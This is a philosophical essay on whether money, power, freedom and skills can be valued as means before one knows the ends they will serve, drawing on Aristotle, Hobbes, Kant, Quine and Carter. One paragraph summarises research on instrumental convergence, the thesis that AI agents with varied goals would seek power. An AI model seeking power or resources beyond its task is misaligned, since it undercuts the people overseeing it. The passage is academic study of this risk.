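# Whether money, power and other all-purpose resources can be valued as means before one knows the ends they will serve

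## The question, and three ways of not knowing the end

People want some things for their own sake and others for what they bring about. Money, power, skill and freedom of action are the usual examples of the second kind, and people tend to want them before they know how they will use them. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked where the worth of such things comes from, and the question is hardest when the person who wants them has no use in mind.

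A man might save a tenth of his wages every month for thirty years with no purchase in mind. His pension will cover his old age, and he has no children to provide for. If a friend asks what the money is for, he can only answer that it will be good to have. He would spend it next week if he found something worth buying, so he is not a miser. But to save it, he has gone without things he wanted, including a few holidays and a better car.

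John Maynard Keynes accounted for people like him in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, which lists eight motives that lead individuals to save. One of them, Independence, is the wish to enjoy the power to do things "without a clear idea or definite intention of specific action". Keynes distinguished it from Precaution (a reserve against unforeseen contingencies), Foresight (provision for needs one can anticipate, such as old age or a child's education) and Avarice, which he described as an unreasonable inhibition against spending as such.

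Keynes's wording does suggest a quick way out. His saver enjoys a *sense* of independence, and a pleasant feeling is as good an end for money to serve as any other. But the feeling seems to depend on the money's being worth having for some other reason. If the bank failed, the man would mind losing the money, and the loss of the feeling would follow from that. So suppose that he gets no special pleasure from his bank balance. Three claims about him still seem true, and they do not fit together:

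1. A means has value only through an end that it serves.
2. The saver has no particular end for the money.
3. The saver values the money as a means, and he is not irrational.

Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes the appeal of the opening claim. We feel, he says, that the value of the means derives from the value of the ends, so any reason to take the means must come from the reasons to pursue the ends. The saver in our case has no particular end, but most people would still say that he is sane and that his bank balance is useful.

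If the money can get its value only from an end, and he has no end for it, then it has no value for him as a means. Either he has been mistaken for thirty years or he values the money in some other way. This argument also assumes that an end must be one that someone could identify. Perhaps *whatever he turns out to want* can serve as an end. This is an odd end, since he may not want the thing yet and could not say what it is, and much of the disagreement among philosophers is over whether it counts.

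Whether someone values a thing as a means is also a separate question from whether they are rational to value it. A man who fills his house with string in case it comes in handy values the string as a means, but he may be irrational to do so. Someone who collects coins for their looks may be rational without valuing them as a means.

### Ends, means and resources

An agent values a final end for its own sake, and values or pursues an instrumental end for the sake of a further end. David Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, illustrates the difference with a two-mile run. The run is a final end for someone who wants to run two miles just to be out running, and an instrumental end for someone who runs to be healthy. For someone who wants some aerobic exercise, it is what Schmidtz calls a constitutive end, because the run is itself the exercise rather than something that leads to it. One run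 can be several of these at once.

Schmidtz uses "end" for what people do pursue, whether or not they ought to. In that sense, saying that the saver has no end for his money describes his aims but leaves open whether there are things he ought to spend it on.

A specific means is a resource useful for one end or a few, such as a ticket for tonight's concert or the key to a particular door. An all-purpose means is useful for a very wide range of ends, as money, power, skill and freedom of action are. In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", without specifying which good. The difference between specific and all-purpose means is one of degree, and it shifts with circumstances. Hobbes remarked that an able commander is highly valued in war but not in peace, and that riches without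 generosity expose a man to envy instead of defending him.

The puzzle hardly arises for specific means. Nobody buys a concert ticket without some idea of going, selling it or giving it away, but a person can seek money without any idea of what they will use it for.

Writers on practical reason often use "means" for actions rather than resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) does the same, and its definition allows an action to be a means to an end even if it has only some chance of helping to bring the end about. So the saver's problem is that he cannot say what his money will be useful for, rather than that it may never help him. The money is quite likely to be useful. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may not need it, but he knows exactly what it is for.

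He does have an end, which is to have money, and he saves to reach it. But having money is itself an instrumental end, so we still have to ask what the money is for.

### Usefulness and valuing

Whether money is useful to a person and whether he cares about it are separate facts, and either can hold without the other. Rae Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) separates them by amending a scheme of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's. A thing has instrumental value when it has value from its effects, and an agent values it instrumentally when she values it for the sake of its effects. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia, but nobody valued it instrumentally until its powers were discovered. A miser's money also has instrumental value, but he values it for its own sake.

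Langton also describes a man who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He values it for the sake of something else, but not for anything it does. So valuing a thing for the sake of something else does not always mean valuing it as a means.

The saver's money plainly has instrumental value, but he may not value it instrumentally. The philosopher Gerald Gaus holds that we value a thing purely instrumentally if we judge it an efficient or necessary instrument for producing some object that we value intrinsically. If the saver must be able to pick out that object, he has made no such judgement, and so on this strict account he does not value his money purely instrumentally.

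Levi Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, discusses Gaus's account and proposes another. On Tenen's view, an agent who values a thing for the sake of something else is prone to want it to contribute to something else, and to treat that want as a reason to acquire or protect the thing, for example. Tenen uses two examples to show that both dispositions are needed. A window-shopper would love to use the goods on display but does not think she has any reason to buy them, so she does not value them for the sake of using them. Nor does a student value the library for the sake of studying if he judges that it would be best to study there tonight but has no desire at all to do so.

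The saver has a stronger claim than either of them to value something as a means. He has made deposits for thirty years, which shows that he thinks he has a reason to, and he wants the money to contribute to something, although there is nothing in particular he wants it to contribute to. Tenen does not require that a chain of means end in something the agent values for its own sake. An endless chain might be irrational, but the agent would still be valuing one thing for the sake of another. This gives some support to the claim that the saver values his money as a means, though whether he is rational is a separate question. The support is weaker for a person who so far values nothing for its own sake, because Tenen works out what someone is prone to want by holding fixed what she already values for its own sake, and for this person there would be nothing to hold fixed.

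### The requirement of instrumental rationality

The ordinary requirement applies to an agent who intends an end and believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means. She must intend that means, or give up the end or the belief.

The saver has a means but no end, so he does not violate the requirement to intend the means to one's ends. The conditions for violating it are also narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who intends to earn a doctorate and knows that she will have to submit some final paperwork, but does not yet intend to submit it. She may trust herself to form the intention when the time comes, and it is not clear that she is incoherent.

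But clearing the man of that charge does not explain why saving is sensible. He also needs a reason to have the money that is strong enough to outweigh the holidays, which would have served ends he actually had. Philosophers often say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, so a reason to achieve an end gives us a reason to take the means. They disagree about the exact principle, since a means can be burdensome, unnecessary or unlikely to work. On any version, though, the saver's reason has to come from some end, and we still need to explain which end that could be.

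### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows what the money is for" can describe three quite different situations, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

Sometimes only an observer doesn't know the end. A bank clerk sees a customer deposit the same sum every month but doesn't know that she is saving for a boat. There is no puzzle about how the customer can value the money as a means, because she knows what it is for. The clerk can still predict that she would welcome a higher interest rate, because nearly anyone would, whatever they were saving for.

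Christian Tarsney (2025) studies this sort of ignorance in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He asks what someone "totally ignorant" of an AI agent's final goals could still predict about its instrumental ones. Behind his question is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which says that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with different goals would pursue them. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), though, even agents that did pursue power might pursue only a little. Tarsney represents the observer's ignorance by a randomly generated utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent in his model has a definite ranking throughout and acts on it.

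In other cases the agent has final ends, or will have them, but does not know which of them the resource will serve. Suppose a woman cares about her brother, her garden and the sea. She saves because her brother may fall ill, her garden wall may collapse, or a friend may offer her a place on a long voyage, and she cannot tell which. Most people who save without a plan are probably like her. The man with thirty years of deposits may be too, since the story doesn't rule out that he cares about things. A student who saves for tastes he expects to acquire at sixty fits less easily, because the ends he expects the money to serve are not yet his.

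The agent may also have no final ends yet. Schmidtz tells the story of Kate, who as a teenager had no idea what she wanted to do with her life but knew that she wanted goals to pursue. Schmidtz calls an aim like hers a maieutic end (the word refers to midwifery), an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. When Kate settles on becoming a surgeon, she no longer has the aim of finding a career, because she has achieved it, and she may come to pursue surgery for its own sake. Money for her education could serve the earlier aim before she knew which career she would choose.

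Kate is not a pure case, because she already has the aim of finding an end. Schmidtz also notes that most people simply find themselves with some goals, such as surviving and being good at what they do. An agent with no final ends may never have existed, but an argument that *any* agent must want money or power would have to hold for such an agent too.

An argument that works for one of these people may fail for another. One such argument is that it makes sense to want money because money helps with most ends. This gives the clerk a good enough basis for prediction, though the customer's own reason for saving is the boat. For the woman with the brother and the garden, the argument also needs the premise that money helps with the things *she* cares about. A hermit whose few ends cost nothing could agree that money helps with most ends and still have no use for it. Kate has no career yet for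 the money to help with, so the argument applies to her only if ends she does not yet hold can already give her reasons, or if wanting to find an end is enough.

### The main answers

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be "empty and vain". He held that wealth is "merely useful and for the sake of something else". One can build on this and say that valuing a means always relates an agent, the means and a particular end for whose sake the agent values it. On this view, someone who saves money without knowing what it is for must either have an end he has not noticed or be making a mistake.

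Hobbes is the natural starting point for the reply that possible ends are enough, since power is worth having for whatever good its holder may later want. In the twentieth century, the American philosopher Alan Gewirth developed a bolder argument with roots in Kant. He argued that anyone who acts at all must value freedom and the abilities that action requires, because nobody can pursue any end without them. In *Philosophy of Money*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel saw money as an almost ironic case of something that is both a final end and not one, which suggests that the saver has come to value his money partly for itself.

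Raz holds that people have reason to facilitate any worthwhile action that they have undefeated reason to take, whether or not it is one of their ends. This would give the saver reasons even if he had not decided on anything. But Raz adds that a person has reason to take a particular step in a plan only if she has adopted the plan and is pursuing it, and the saver has not adopted one.

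## The view that every means needs a particular end

The strictest answer to the puzzle is that the saver must be saving for something, even if he cannot say what. If he isn't saving for anything, he does not value his money as a means, and we were wrong to say that he did.

This answer rests on three-place grounding, an analysis of what it takes to value something as a means. A means has to be a means to something, just as a taller person has to be taller than someone. Someone must also have that end and connect the means to it. A man who wants to get into his cellar may have the right key in his pocket, but if he thinks it is the key to the shed, he does not value it for the sake of getting into the cellar. So an instrumental end always relates an agent S, a means M and an end F, and the full statement is "S values M for the sake of F".

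In the bank example, S is the customer, M is her monthly deposit and F is the boat. If we delete the boat, we are left with "she values her deposits for the sake of", which is not yet a claim about her. So on this analysis, a person with nothing to put in for F isn't valuing the thing instrumentally, and therefore isn't making a mistake about means, although she may enjoy having it.

The end F need not be a final end. Aristotle opens his *Ethics* with a chain in which bridle-making serves riding and riding serves strategy, whose end is victory. Each link is a separate case of the three-place relation, and the end F of one link is the means M of the next. Wealth can also be an F (Aristotle lists it as the end of economics), but then we have to ask what the wealth is for.

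F does not have to be very particular either. A bridle-maker knows that the bridle is for riding, even if he does not know which horse will wear it or when. The woman who saves because of her brother, her garden and a possible voyage values her savings for the sake of each, so the relation holds three times, with a different F each time.

We can test whether those three ends account for all of her interest in the money. Suppose that her brother recovers, she sells the house with the garden, and she goes off the sea. Would she now give her savings away? Most people would not, and some would say that they might need the money for something else. That remainder is what a defender of particular ends has to explain. (The philosopher Ian Carter's term for value of this sort, in the case of freedom, is non-specific value.)

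### The case for requiring one

One argument for this view starts from how people reason about means. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, K. L. Sylvan argues that we can do without the idea of instrumental rationality, but first sets out what instrumental reasoning would have to be. The reasoner starts with an intention to bring about some state of affairs, such as peace, and believes that some action or resource, such as disarmament, would help. She ends with an intention to take that means in order to bring about that state. The saver has no particular end in mind, so he cannot have decided to make his deposits by reasoning in this way.

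Sylvan also draws a distinction that counts against the saver, between a means to an end and something that only puts a person in a position to pursue it. Someone who walks to the park to fly a kite, for example, does not treat the walk as a means of flying it. One could say the same of a bank balance, which puts its owner in a position to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word more broadly and counts meeting a precondition, such as registering for a conference, as a means to attending it. If Sylvan is right about the word, most all-purpose means are not means until someone uses them. But that would be as true for the customer who is saving for a boat as for the man who is saving for nothing, so the distinction cannot show what is peculiar about the man.

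A second argument is that we can't tell what counts as a means until we know the end. In *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, Rory O'Connell (2024) criticises the common view that the truth of means-end reasoning doesn't depend on how an agent conceives of her ends or why she has them. On O'Connell's alternative, the content of a thought about means comes from the agent's conception of her end, including an understanding of her final ends as good in themselves. Suppose two people want to win a chess match, one for the prize and one for the pleasure of outplaying a good opponent. Bribing the opponent would be a means to the prize but not to that pleasure. If the saver calls his money a means but has no conception of an end, then on a view like O'Connell's it's unclear what he could be thinking.

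The third argument starts from the premise that an instrumental end loses its point when a person stops caring about the further end it serves. Schmidtz observes that if Kate the surgeon had wanted her career only for its prestige, and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her grounds for it. There seems to be nothing the saver could stop caring about that would remove his grounds for making deposits, which is normally a sign that someone values a thing for its own sake.

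I find this the best of the three arguments, but it overlooks another way in which an instrumental end can lose its point.

Suppose the government announced that it would stop honouring a saver's banknotes at the end of the month. He would hurry to exchange them, and if he couldn't, he would lose interest in them. A man who loved the notes for themselves would have no reason to do either. So the saver's attitude depends on what the money can do, though not on any one thing it can do.

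### Aristotle on the regress

The best-known argument for the view is Aristotle's, that desire would be empty if the chain of means went on forever. One way to develop this is to suppose that each thing in the chain gets its worth from the next. If the chain never ends, nothing in it has worth of its own from which the rest could get theirs.

The chain might also run in a circle. Schmidtz describes one in which we need to survive to pursue careers and bring up children, and we acquire ends like these partly because having something to live for helps us survive. He doesn't think the circle is vicious, because each link is an empirical claim that could be false. But people in it still pursue careers and bring up children for their own sake, so even this circle contains final ends.

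Even if Aristotle is right that every chain of means must stop at a final end, it doesn't follow that the saver needs a particular end in view. His chain has one link, from the deposits to the money, and beyond that it is unfinished rather than endless. Aristotle's argument requires the chain to finish somewhere, but it could do so without the saver knowing where.

Aristotle settles on happiness as the end where the regress stops, which we always choose for itself and never for the sake of anything else. W. F. R. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, reads the passage as saying that every man has, or should have, a single end. This doesn't follow from the regress alone, since every road may lead to some town without all of them leading to the same one. Aristotle is more careful. He begins with an "if" and later allows that there may be several final ends, in which case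 we would be looking for the most final.

Perhaps the saver is saving for happiness, like everyone else. Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good sounds like a platitude, and notes that the same man identifies it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. The friend who asked what the money was for would not learn much from the answer. But an unspecific end can still give a means its point. Sylvan borrows an example of a diner who wants something light and vegetarian and chooses the only salad that fits. Choosing the salad makes her general end specific, which Sylvan says is not the same as taking a means to it. But she must also have brought some money to the restaurant, and that money was a means from the moment she left home, before she had seen the menu.

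Her end was definite enough to rule out the steak. Happiness rules out much less, and "whatever I turn out to want" rules out nothing in advance. The less an end rules out, the less it helps someone choose a means, and a defender of particular ends can fairly ask at what point it stops being an end.

### Plato on wealth without knowledge

Plato's *Euthydemus* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924) contains an argument that bears more directly on money. Socrates gets Cleinias to agree that good things benefit us only if we use them. Food does nothing for a man who doesn't eat it, and a carpenter with all his tools and plenty of wood gains nothing if he does no carpentry. Socrates adds that we must use things rightly, since using a thing wrongly does more harm than leaving it alone. Knowledge makes us use things rightly, as knowledge of carpentry does with wood.

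Socrates concludes that a person without sense is better off with less, because someone who is poor, weak or without high position does less and so makes fewer mistakes. He argues that wealth and strength are greater evils than poverty and weakness when someone uses them ignorantly, because they make that person more able to act on bad judgment. He says such things have no worth in themselves.

The saver has left his money alone for thirty years, so he seems to be like the idle carpenter. But a carpenter who is going to start work on Monday is better placed today than one with no tools, so Cleinias's answer is convincing only about someone who never starts work.

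The knowledge Socrates asks for is also different from having an end in view. A good carpenter knows how to use a saw before anyone has ordered a table, and the saver may have excellent judgement about spending before there is anything he wants to buy. So Plato's argument applies to the foolish saver rather than the undecided one. Socrates even advises Cleinias to become as wise as possible by all available means, without asking what he intends to do with his life. The only end Socrates mentions is happiness, which he says we all want.

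The argument does refute one weak defence of the saver, that having more money can never hurt, because someone who will spend it badly may be worse off for having it.

### Two readings of "for the sake of an end"

The arguments so far suggest that a means needs an end, but they leave open whether the person must have a particular one. These are different claims, which can be written using ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then".

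- **Particular reading:** ∃F (F is an end of S ∧ S values M for the sake of F). There is some identified end for whose sake S values the means.
- **General reading:** S values M so that ∀F (S has or comes to have F → M helps S to achieve F). S values the means for the sake of whichever ends S has or will have.

On the particular reading, we first identify an end and then say that S values the means for the sake of that end. On the general reading, we mention ends only in saying what S wants the means to do, so nobody has to identify a particular one.

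The philosopher W. V. Quine drew the same contrast for wanting, in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). If I say that I want a sloop (a kind of sailing boat), I may mean that there is a certain sloop that I want. But I may be after mere "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop would do. Quine's first way of writing the two down was as follows:

- ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x).
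- I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x).

Someone can want relief from slooplessness without wanting any particular sloop. Quine gives a similar example about Witold, who may wish for a president because he has a candidate in mind, or only because he would like his country to have that form of government. Quine attributes the ambiguity to two senses of verbs like "want". S. Marc Cohen (2008), in a teaching handout on Quine, observes that when we write the sentences out, the difference looks like one of scope, meaning whether "there is" stands outside or inside the wish.

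Neither the general reading nor the particular one entails the other. A person may want her future ends to go well without saving for any particular end. The customer may care about her boat and give no thought to what she will want afterwards.

Quine then found a difficulty in his own notation that is useful to anyone who thinks the saver has overlooked one of his ends. Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy. He also vaguely knows a respectable man called Ortcutt, whom he once saw at the beach, and would sincerely deny that Ortcutt is a spy. But Ortcutt is the man in the brown hat. Whether Ralph believes something about a man can depend on how he thinks of him, and the same seems true of ends. Perhaps the saver resolved long ago never to ask his brother-in-law for a loan. That resolution might explain every deposit he has made, even if he sincerely denies that this is what the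 money is for.

We could always rescue the particular reading by supposing a hidden end of this kind, so we need evidence for it. The natural evidence would be a change in the saver's behaviour when the end goes. If the brother-in-law dies and the deposits continue as before, he was at most part of the explanation.

### Whether "whichever ends I come to have" is an end

The sloop example shows that a person can want something without wanting a particular thing. She can also take means to that end, and it would make sense for her to open a sloop fund before she has looked at a single boat. Defenders of the general reading want to say that the saver's account is a fund of the same sort.

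But the woman with the sloop fund has a definite end, owning a sloop, and just hasn't decided which one, while the saver has not settled on an end. To make the cases match, we have to attribute to him a higher-level end, that his other ends be achieved, whatever they are. If he has that end now, it can fill the third place, and even the particular reading is true of him.

Someone might want money because he wants his future ends to be achieved, whatever they turn out to be. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make him long for a green button and then sell him one for a penny. If he wanted his ends to be achieved for its own sake, this would be a cheap way to get some of what he wants. He would probably think the offer silly, because he wants money for things he will care about and does not want to care about things just so that he can have them. But if he wants his future ends to be achieved only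 for the sake of those ends, then this higher-level end is itself instrumental, and we still have to say what it is for.

The exact content of this end is also hard to state. If it is that *every* end he comes to have should be achieved with the money's help, it is too demanding, since money will not help with all of them. It would also be trivially satisfied if he never came to have any ends. If it is only that *some* end of his should be achieved, it is too easy to achieve, since he need only want a biscuit and buy one.

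The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem. Suppose I have reason to visit my mother. I cannot visit her without either visiting her or buying a drum kit. If doing one or the other counts as a necessary means to visiting her, and buying a drum kit is a sufficient means to doing one or the other, then I seem to have a reason to buy a drum kit. Almost anything can count as a means to an end of the form "this or that", and "some end or other" is the longest possible list of such alternatives.

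A cautious defender might instead claim that, for every end F, if the saver comes to have F, he will *then* value the money for the sake of F. This is probably true, but it is only about what he will value the money for later, and doesn't imply that he values it as a means today. It would be just as true of a man who had never thought about money and was about to find some in the street.

Still, people do act for the sake of things they can describe but not identify. Before an election, a caretaker may get an office ready for whoever becomes the next mayor. It would be odd to insist that he must have a candidate in mind, or that he is not doing it for anyone. His work makes sense because he expects there to be a mayor. If the town had abolished the post, the words "for the next mayor" would still be grammatical, but they would describe nobody.

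"Whichever ends I come to have" seems to work in the same way. It can fill the third place for someone who has ends, or can expect to have them, and who cares now how they will go. The woman whose three concerns have lapsed can reasonably expect to have others, and it would be perverse to say that she has stopped valuing her savings as a means. So the demand for an identified end looks too strict as an account of what valuing a means is. Whether she has good reason to value her savings this way is a separate question that depends on whether ends she does not yet hold can count for her now.

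### An agent with no final ends

The hardest case is an agent with no final ends, who might still have a long string of instrumental ends. If Aristotle is right, none of them would have any point. It would not help to say that the agent values usefulness in general. Sylvan quotes Hannah Arendt, who thought that a society of craftsmen comes to do everything for the sake of usefulness and that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness".

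In his 1992 essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Harry Frankfurt suggests that having a final end may be useful even if the end itself is not. Solving chess problems may lead to nothing, but devotion to them may get a lonely man out of bed in the morning. Schmidtz's distinction between choosing an end and pursuing it allows for this, since a person can have one reason for acquiring an end and another for pursuing it.

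According to Knowt's study notes, *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, Frankfurt thinks final ends are useful because they give our activities direction, make what we do seem important and keep us mentally alive. Without them, life would be one of indifference and boredom. The notes add that pursuing an end can also be boring if the work it requires is too routine or too costly. The notes are unsigned and so are weak authority for the details, but Schmidtz also credits Frankfurt with suggesting that a wish to avoid boredom could drive someone to look for things to live for.

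If this is right, an agent with no final ends would have a use for some. It would also have a use for money or freedom if these help people find things worth pursuing. This seems to be a reason for wanting all-purpose means that does not depend on already having any ends.

Boredom can give the agent a reason to acquire final ends only if it minds being bored. If it does mind, it wants to escape boredom, and unless it wants this for the sake of something further, escaping boredom is already one of its final ends, so it never lacked final ends. If it does not mind, it has no reason to care that final ends would relieve its boredom. The same problem arises for direction, importance and anything else that final ends might bring.

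One might answer that final ends would be good for the agent whether it cares or not. Nandi Theunissen argues in *The Value of Humanity* that the capacity for final ends makes human beings valuable because it enables us to be good for ourselves. Someone who holds that reasons come from independent value, rather than from what people want, could add that even an indifferent agent has reason to acquire some ends, and so to get what it needs to acquire them. This may well be true, but it shows only that some things would be useful to the agent, not that the agent values them as means.

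Frankfurt's own view of deliberation creates a further difficulty for this agent. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt says that a person can't inquire into how to live unless he already cares about some things. Schmidtz accepts a version of this. He compares our first ends to a launching pad that we can leave behind after takeoff, but he agrees that we need some given desire to start from, such as the desire to survive. He concedes that, for people with no desire to live, his argument has no starting point unless another desire can replace that one.

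So Frankfurt's argument applies to the teenage Kate, who already wanted to find an end, but not to an agent who wants nothing, not even to want something. That agent may still acquire an end by accident, as people sometimes come to care about a person or a subject without choosing to, and it may even foresee doing so tomorrow. But we can say it has a use for money today only if we suppose that it already cares how tomorrow's end will turn out, and then it would already care about something.

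## The view that possible ends are enough

The woman who no longer had her brother, her garden or the sea to save for kept her money because she expected to care about other things later. Some philosophers think this is reason enough to value it. On their view, a means can be worth having for the range of ends it might serve, and a person can value it for that reason without picking out any one of them. Passages in Hobbes and Kant support this view, though the two relied on different ideas of a possible end.

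### Hobbes on power

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines power without saying which good it will obtain. In the same chapter, he divides power into two kinds. Natural power consists of outstanding faculties of body or mind, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Instrumental power consists of riches, reputation, friends and other things that people acquire through their natural powers or by luck, and that help them acquire more. He compares the growth of power to a heavy body in motion, which goes faster the further it travels. A rich man can spend years using his money to make friends and his friends to make money without deciding what any of it is for.

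In the next chapter, Hobbes explains why people live this way. He denies that there is any utmost aim or greatest good such as the old moral philosophers wrote about. He thinks happiness is a continual progress of desire from one object to another, and that a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses have stopped. So a man wants not only to enjoy something once, but also "to assure for ever, the way of his future desire".

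This is less of a challenge to Aristotle than it looks. Hobbes rejects a single end in which all desire would come to rest, but a man who wants his dinner today and company tomorrow may want each for its own sake. His chains of means do finish, and then new ones start. (Hobbes also describes attaining one object as only the way to the next. If he meant that people want each object merely for the sake of the one after it, Aristotle's complaint about empty desire would apply to them.)

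Hobbes adds the prediction that people will have further desires as long as they live. The caretaker could get the office ready for the next mayor because there was going to be one. In the same way, Hobbes's man can store up power for his next desire without knowing what it will be. He must also care now whether he will be able to satisfy it. Hobbes treats this as a fact about people in general and doesn't ask whether they would be wrong to be different.

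Hobbes's best-known remark on the subject, that all mankind has "a perpetuall and restlesse desire of Power after power", rests partly on the threat from rivals. He says a man cannot secure the means to live well that he already has without acquiring more, and that even kings try to secure their power with laws at home and wars abroad. This reason for wanting power does not depend on being unsure of one's ends. A king who wanted only to hunt in his own forest for the rest of his life would still need an army if his neighbour wanted the forest. Nobody is after the saver's bank balance, so only what Hobbes says about future desire applies to him.

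### Kant on skills and talents

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant discusses imperatives about what to do if we want a certain end. Some concern happiness, which he thinks everyone actually wants. Others, which he calls imperatives of skill, concern ends that a person might or might not have. An imperative of skill does not depend on whether the end is good. A doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as instructions.

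Kant then discusses parents, who don't know early in a child's life which ends the child will come to have, and so have their children learn a great many things. They can't say that the child will adopt any particular end, only that he might. Kant complains, however, that parents take so much trouble over skills that they commonly neglect to teach their children to judge which ends are worth having, and the Socrates of the *Euthydemus* would have agreed with him.

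An imperative of skill does not require anyone to acquire the skill. "If you want to navigate, learn the stars" gives a child a reason to learn the stars only if he wants to navigate. So the parents must have some other reason to pay for the lessons, and the obvious one is that they love the child and want his life to go well, whatever he does with it. This makes them a good example of the general reading, except that the ends will be the child's. But their love for the child is an end they already have, while his wanting to navigate when he is thirty is merely possible.

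In a later passage, Kant describes a man who finds that he has a talent he could make useful, but who would rather enjoy himself than work at it. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone live like this. The world could carry on if they did, but Kant says the man cannot will it. As a rational being, he necessarily wills the development of all his capacities, because they serve him for all sorts of possible purposes.

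Hobbes predicts that desires will keep coming. Kant speaks only of possible purposes, yet he draws a much stronger conclusion, that a rational being *must* will the means to them. Gewirth later argued for a similar necessity in the case of freedom. It is hard to see how mere possibility could support Kant's conclusion, because even things hardly worth keeping have possible purposes. A man who fills his house with string can truthfully say that every piece has one, and a film director might one day want a ticket for a tram that stopped running in 1962.

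There is also too little time to develop every capacity. A student choosing between the violin and Greek has to ask which purposes he is likely to have and how much they will matter to him, so he needs a forecast, as Hobbes did. Kant also says that our capacities are *given* to us for our possible purposes, which suggests that he was relying on some idea of what nature intends. If so, the student's reason to practise would come from nature's purposes as well as his own.

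### Carter's account of non-specific value

The most developed modern version of the view is about freedom. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter asked why anyone would care how much freedom a person has, as opposed to which things she is free to do. He answered that freedom has non-specific value. By his definition, freedom has this kind of value if its value "cannot be described wholly in terms of" the other valuable things that specific freedoms bring about or partly constitute (quoted in Huseynli, *Bivalent Social Freedom*, 2023).

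The freedom to cross a road has specific value because it lets us get to the other side. A set of freedoms has non-specific value simply as freedom. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), Carter explained that this non-specific value must depend on how much freedom the set contains. He calls the total a person's overall freedom and thinks we have to measure it without asking how good the available actions are. If we gave better options more weight, we would be measuring the value of the options rather than the amount of freedom.

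The economist Robert Sugden objected that any way of counting actions depends on some evaluative point of view. Carter replied to Costella that the choice of a measure may depend on one, but the measure itself can still be free of evaluative terms. For example, a government might have moral reasons for measuring poverty by income, but its income figures would contain no moral judgements. This problem is less pressing for money, which is already counted in units such as pounds.

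Carter distinguishes several ways freedom can be valuable. It has instrumental value if it is causally necessary for some other valuable thing, or a necessary part of a set of conditions that would together be enough to produce it. It has constitutive value if it is part of what the other thing is. Both kinds of value can be specific or non-specific. Freedom has intrinsic value if it is an end in itself, so that its value neither reduces to nor depends on the value of anything else. Carter also describes unconditional value, which would mean that more freedom is always better and that we should never trade it for peace, equality or anything else. Neither he nor Huseynli could find anyone who had defended this view.

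Carter thinks that freedom partly constitutes autonomy, because a person directs her own life only if she could have done something else. If the saver wants money because having options is part of running his own life, then running his own life is his end. He has that end now and could tell his friend about it, so the particular reading is true of him. If instead he values freedom intrinsically, he does not value it as a means. Of the kinds of value Carter lists, only non-specific instrumental value would support the general reading. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, defines this as the value freedom has as a means to several possible ends, independently of the value of any specific one.

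### The argument from ignorance

Carter's main argument for this sort of value comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that progress depends on people trying things whose results nobody could have predicted. A government that protected only the freedoms it knew to be useful would suppress some whose uses nobody had discovered yet. Hayek thought he benefited mostly from other people's use of freedom, including freedoms he could never have used himself.

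This argument is about societies, and Carter adds a version for individuals. A person can't be certain what she will want in the future, so she can't be certain which freedoms will help her get it. Other things being equal, the best way to make sure she has the right ones is to have as much freedom as possible.

Hayek's argument concerns ignorance of means, while Carter's addition concerns ignorance of ends. Suppose a government wants a cure for a disease and lets its scientists choose their own research because nobody knows which line will work. Their freedom has non-specific value, since nobody can say which part of it will matter, but everyone knows what it is for. The saver already has the means and doesn't know the end. So someone could accept everything Hayek says about progress and still hold that a means needs a particular end. Only Carter's argument about future desires supports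 the saver's case.

Huseynli, whose thesis Carter co-supervised, gives a recent example of that argument. Gökalp, a Turkish citizen, strongly dislikes the idea of writing a book on Lenin. Huseynli argues that the freedom to write one is still instrumentally valuable to Gökalp, and not because of its content. The Bolsheviks might seize power in Turkey, and he might then need to write the book. But it is hard to explain why Gökalp should want this freedom without mentioning Lenin and the Bolsheviks. If a Bolshevik coup became less likely, the freedom would be worth less to him, so its value looks like specific value multiplied by a very small probability.

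In another of Huseynli's examples, two doctoral students in Leningrad, Nikita and Rinat, can succeed as scholars only if they write dissertations on Lenin. Nikita's eyesight fails and he can no longer read the archives, while Rinat's supervisor rejects his proposal. Nobody is preventing Nikita from writing, so in one sense he is still free to do so, but Huseynli concludes that this freedom is no use to his career because he needed the ability to write the dissertation. The argument from ignorance is therefore a reason to collect abilities rather than mere freedoms. This applies to money too, since a man without any is free to walk into a shop but isn't able to buy whatever he turns out to want.

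### The thesis that only specific freedoms matter

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka both denied that we have any interest in freedom as such. Dworkin pointed out that when New York makes Lexington Avenue one-way, it takes away a freedom from drivers, but nobody thinks it has violated their rights. People would object to a ban on political speech because of what speech is for, not because the ban took away more freedom than the one-way rule did.

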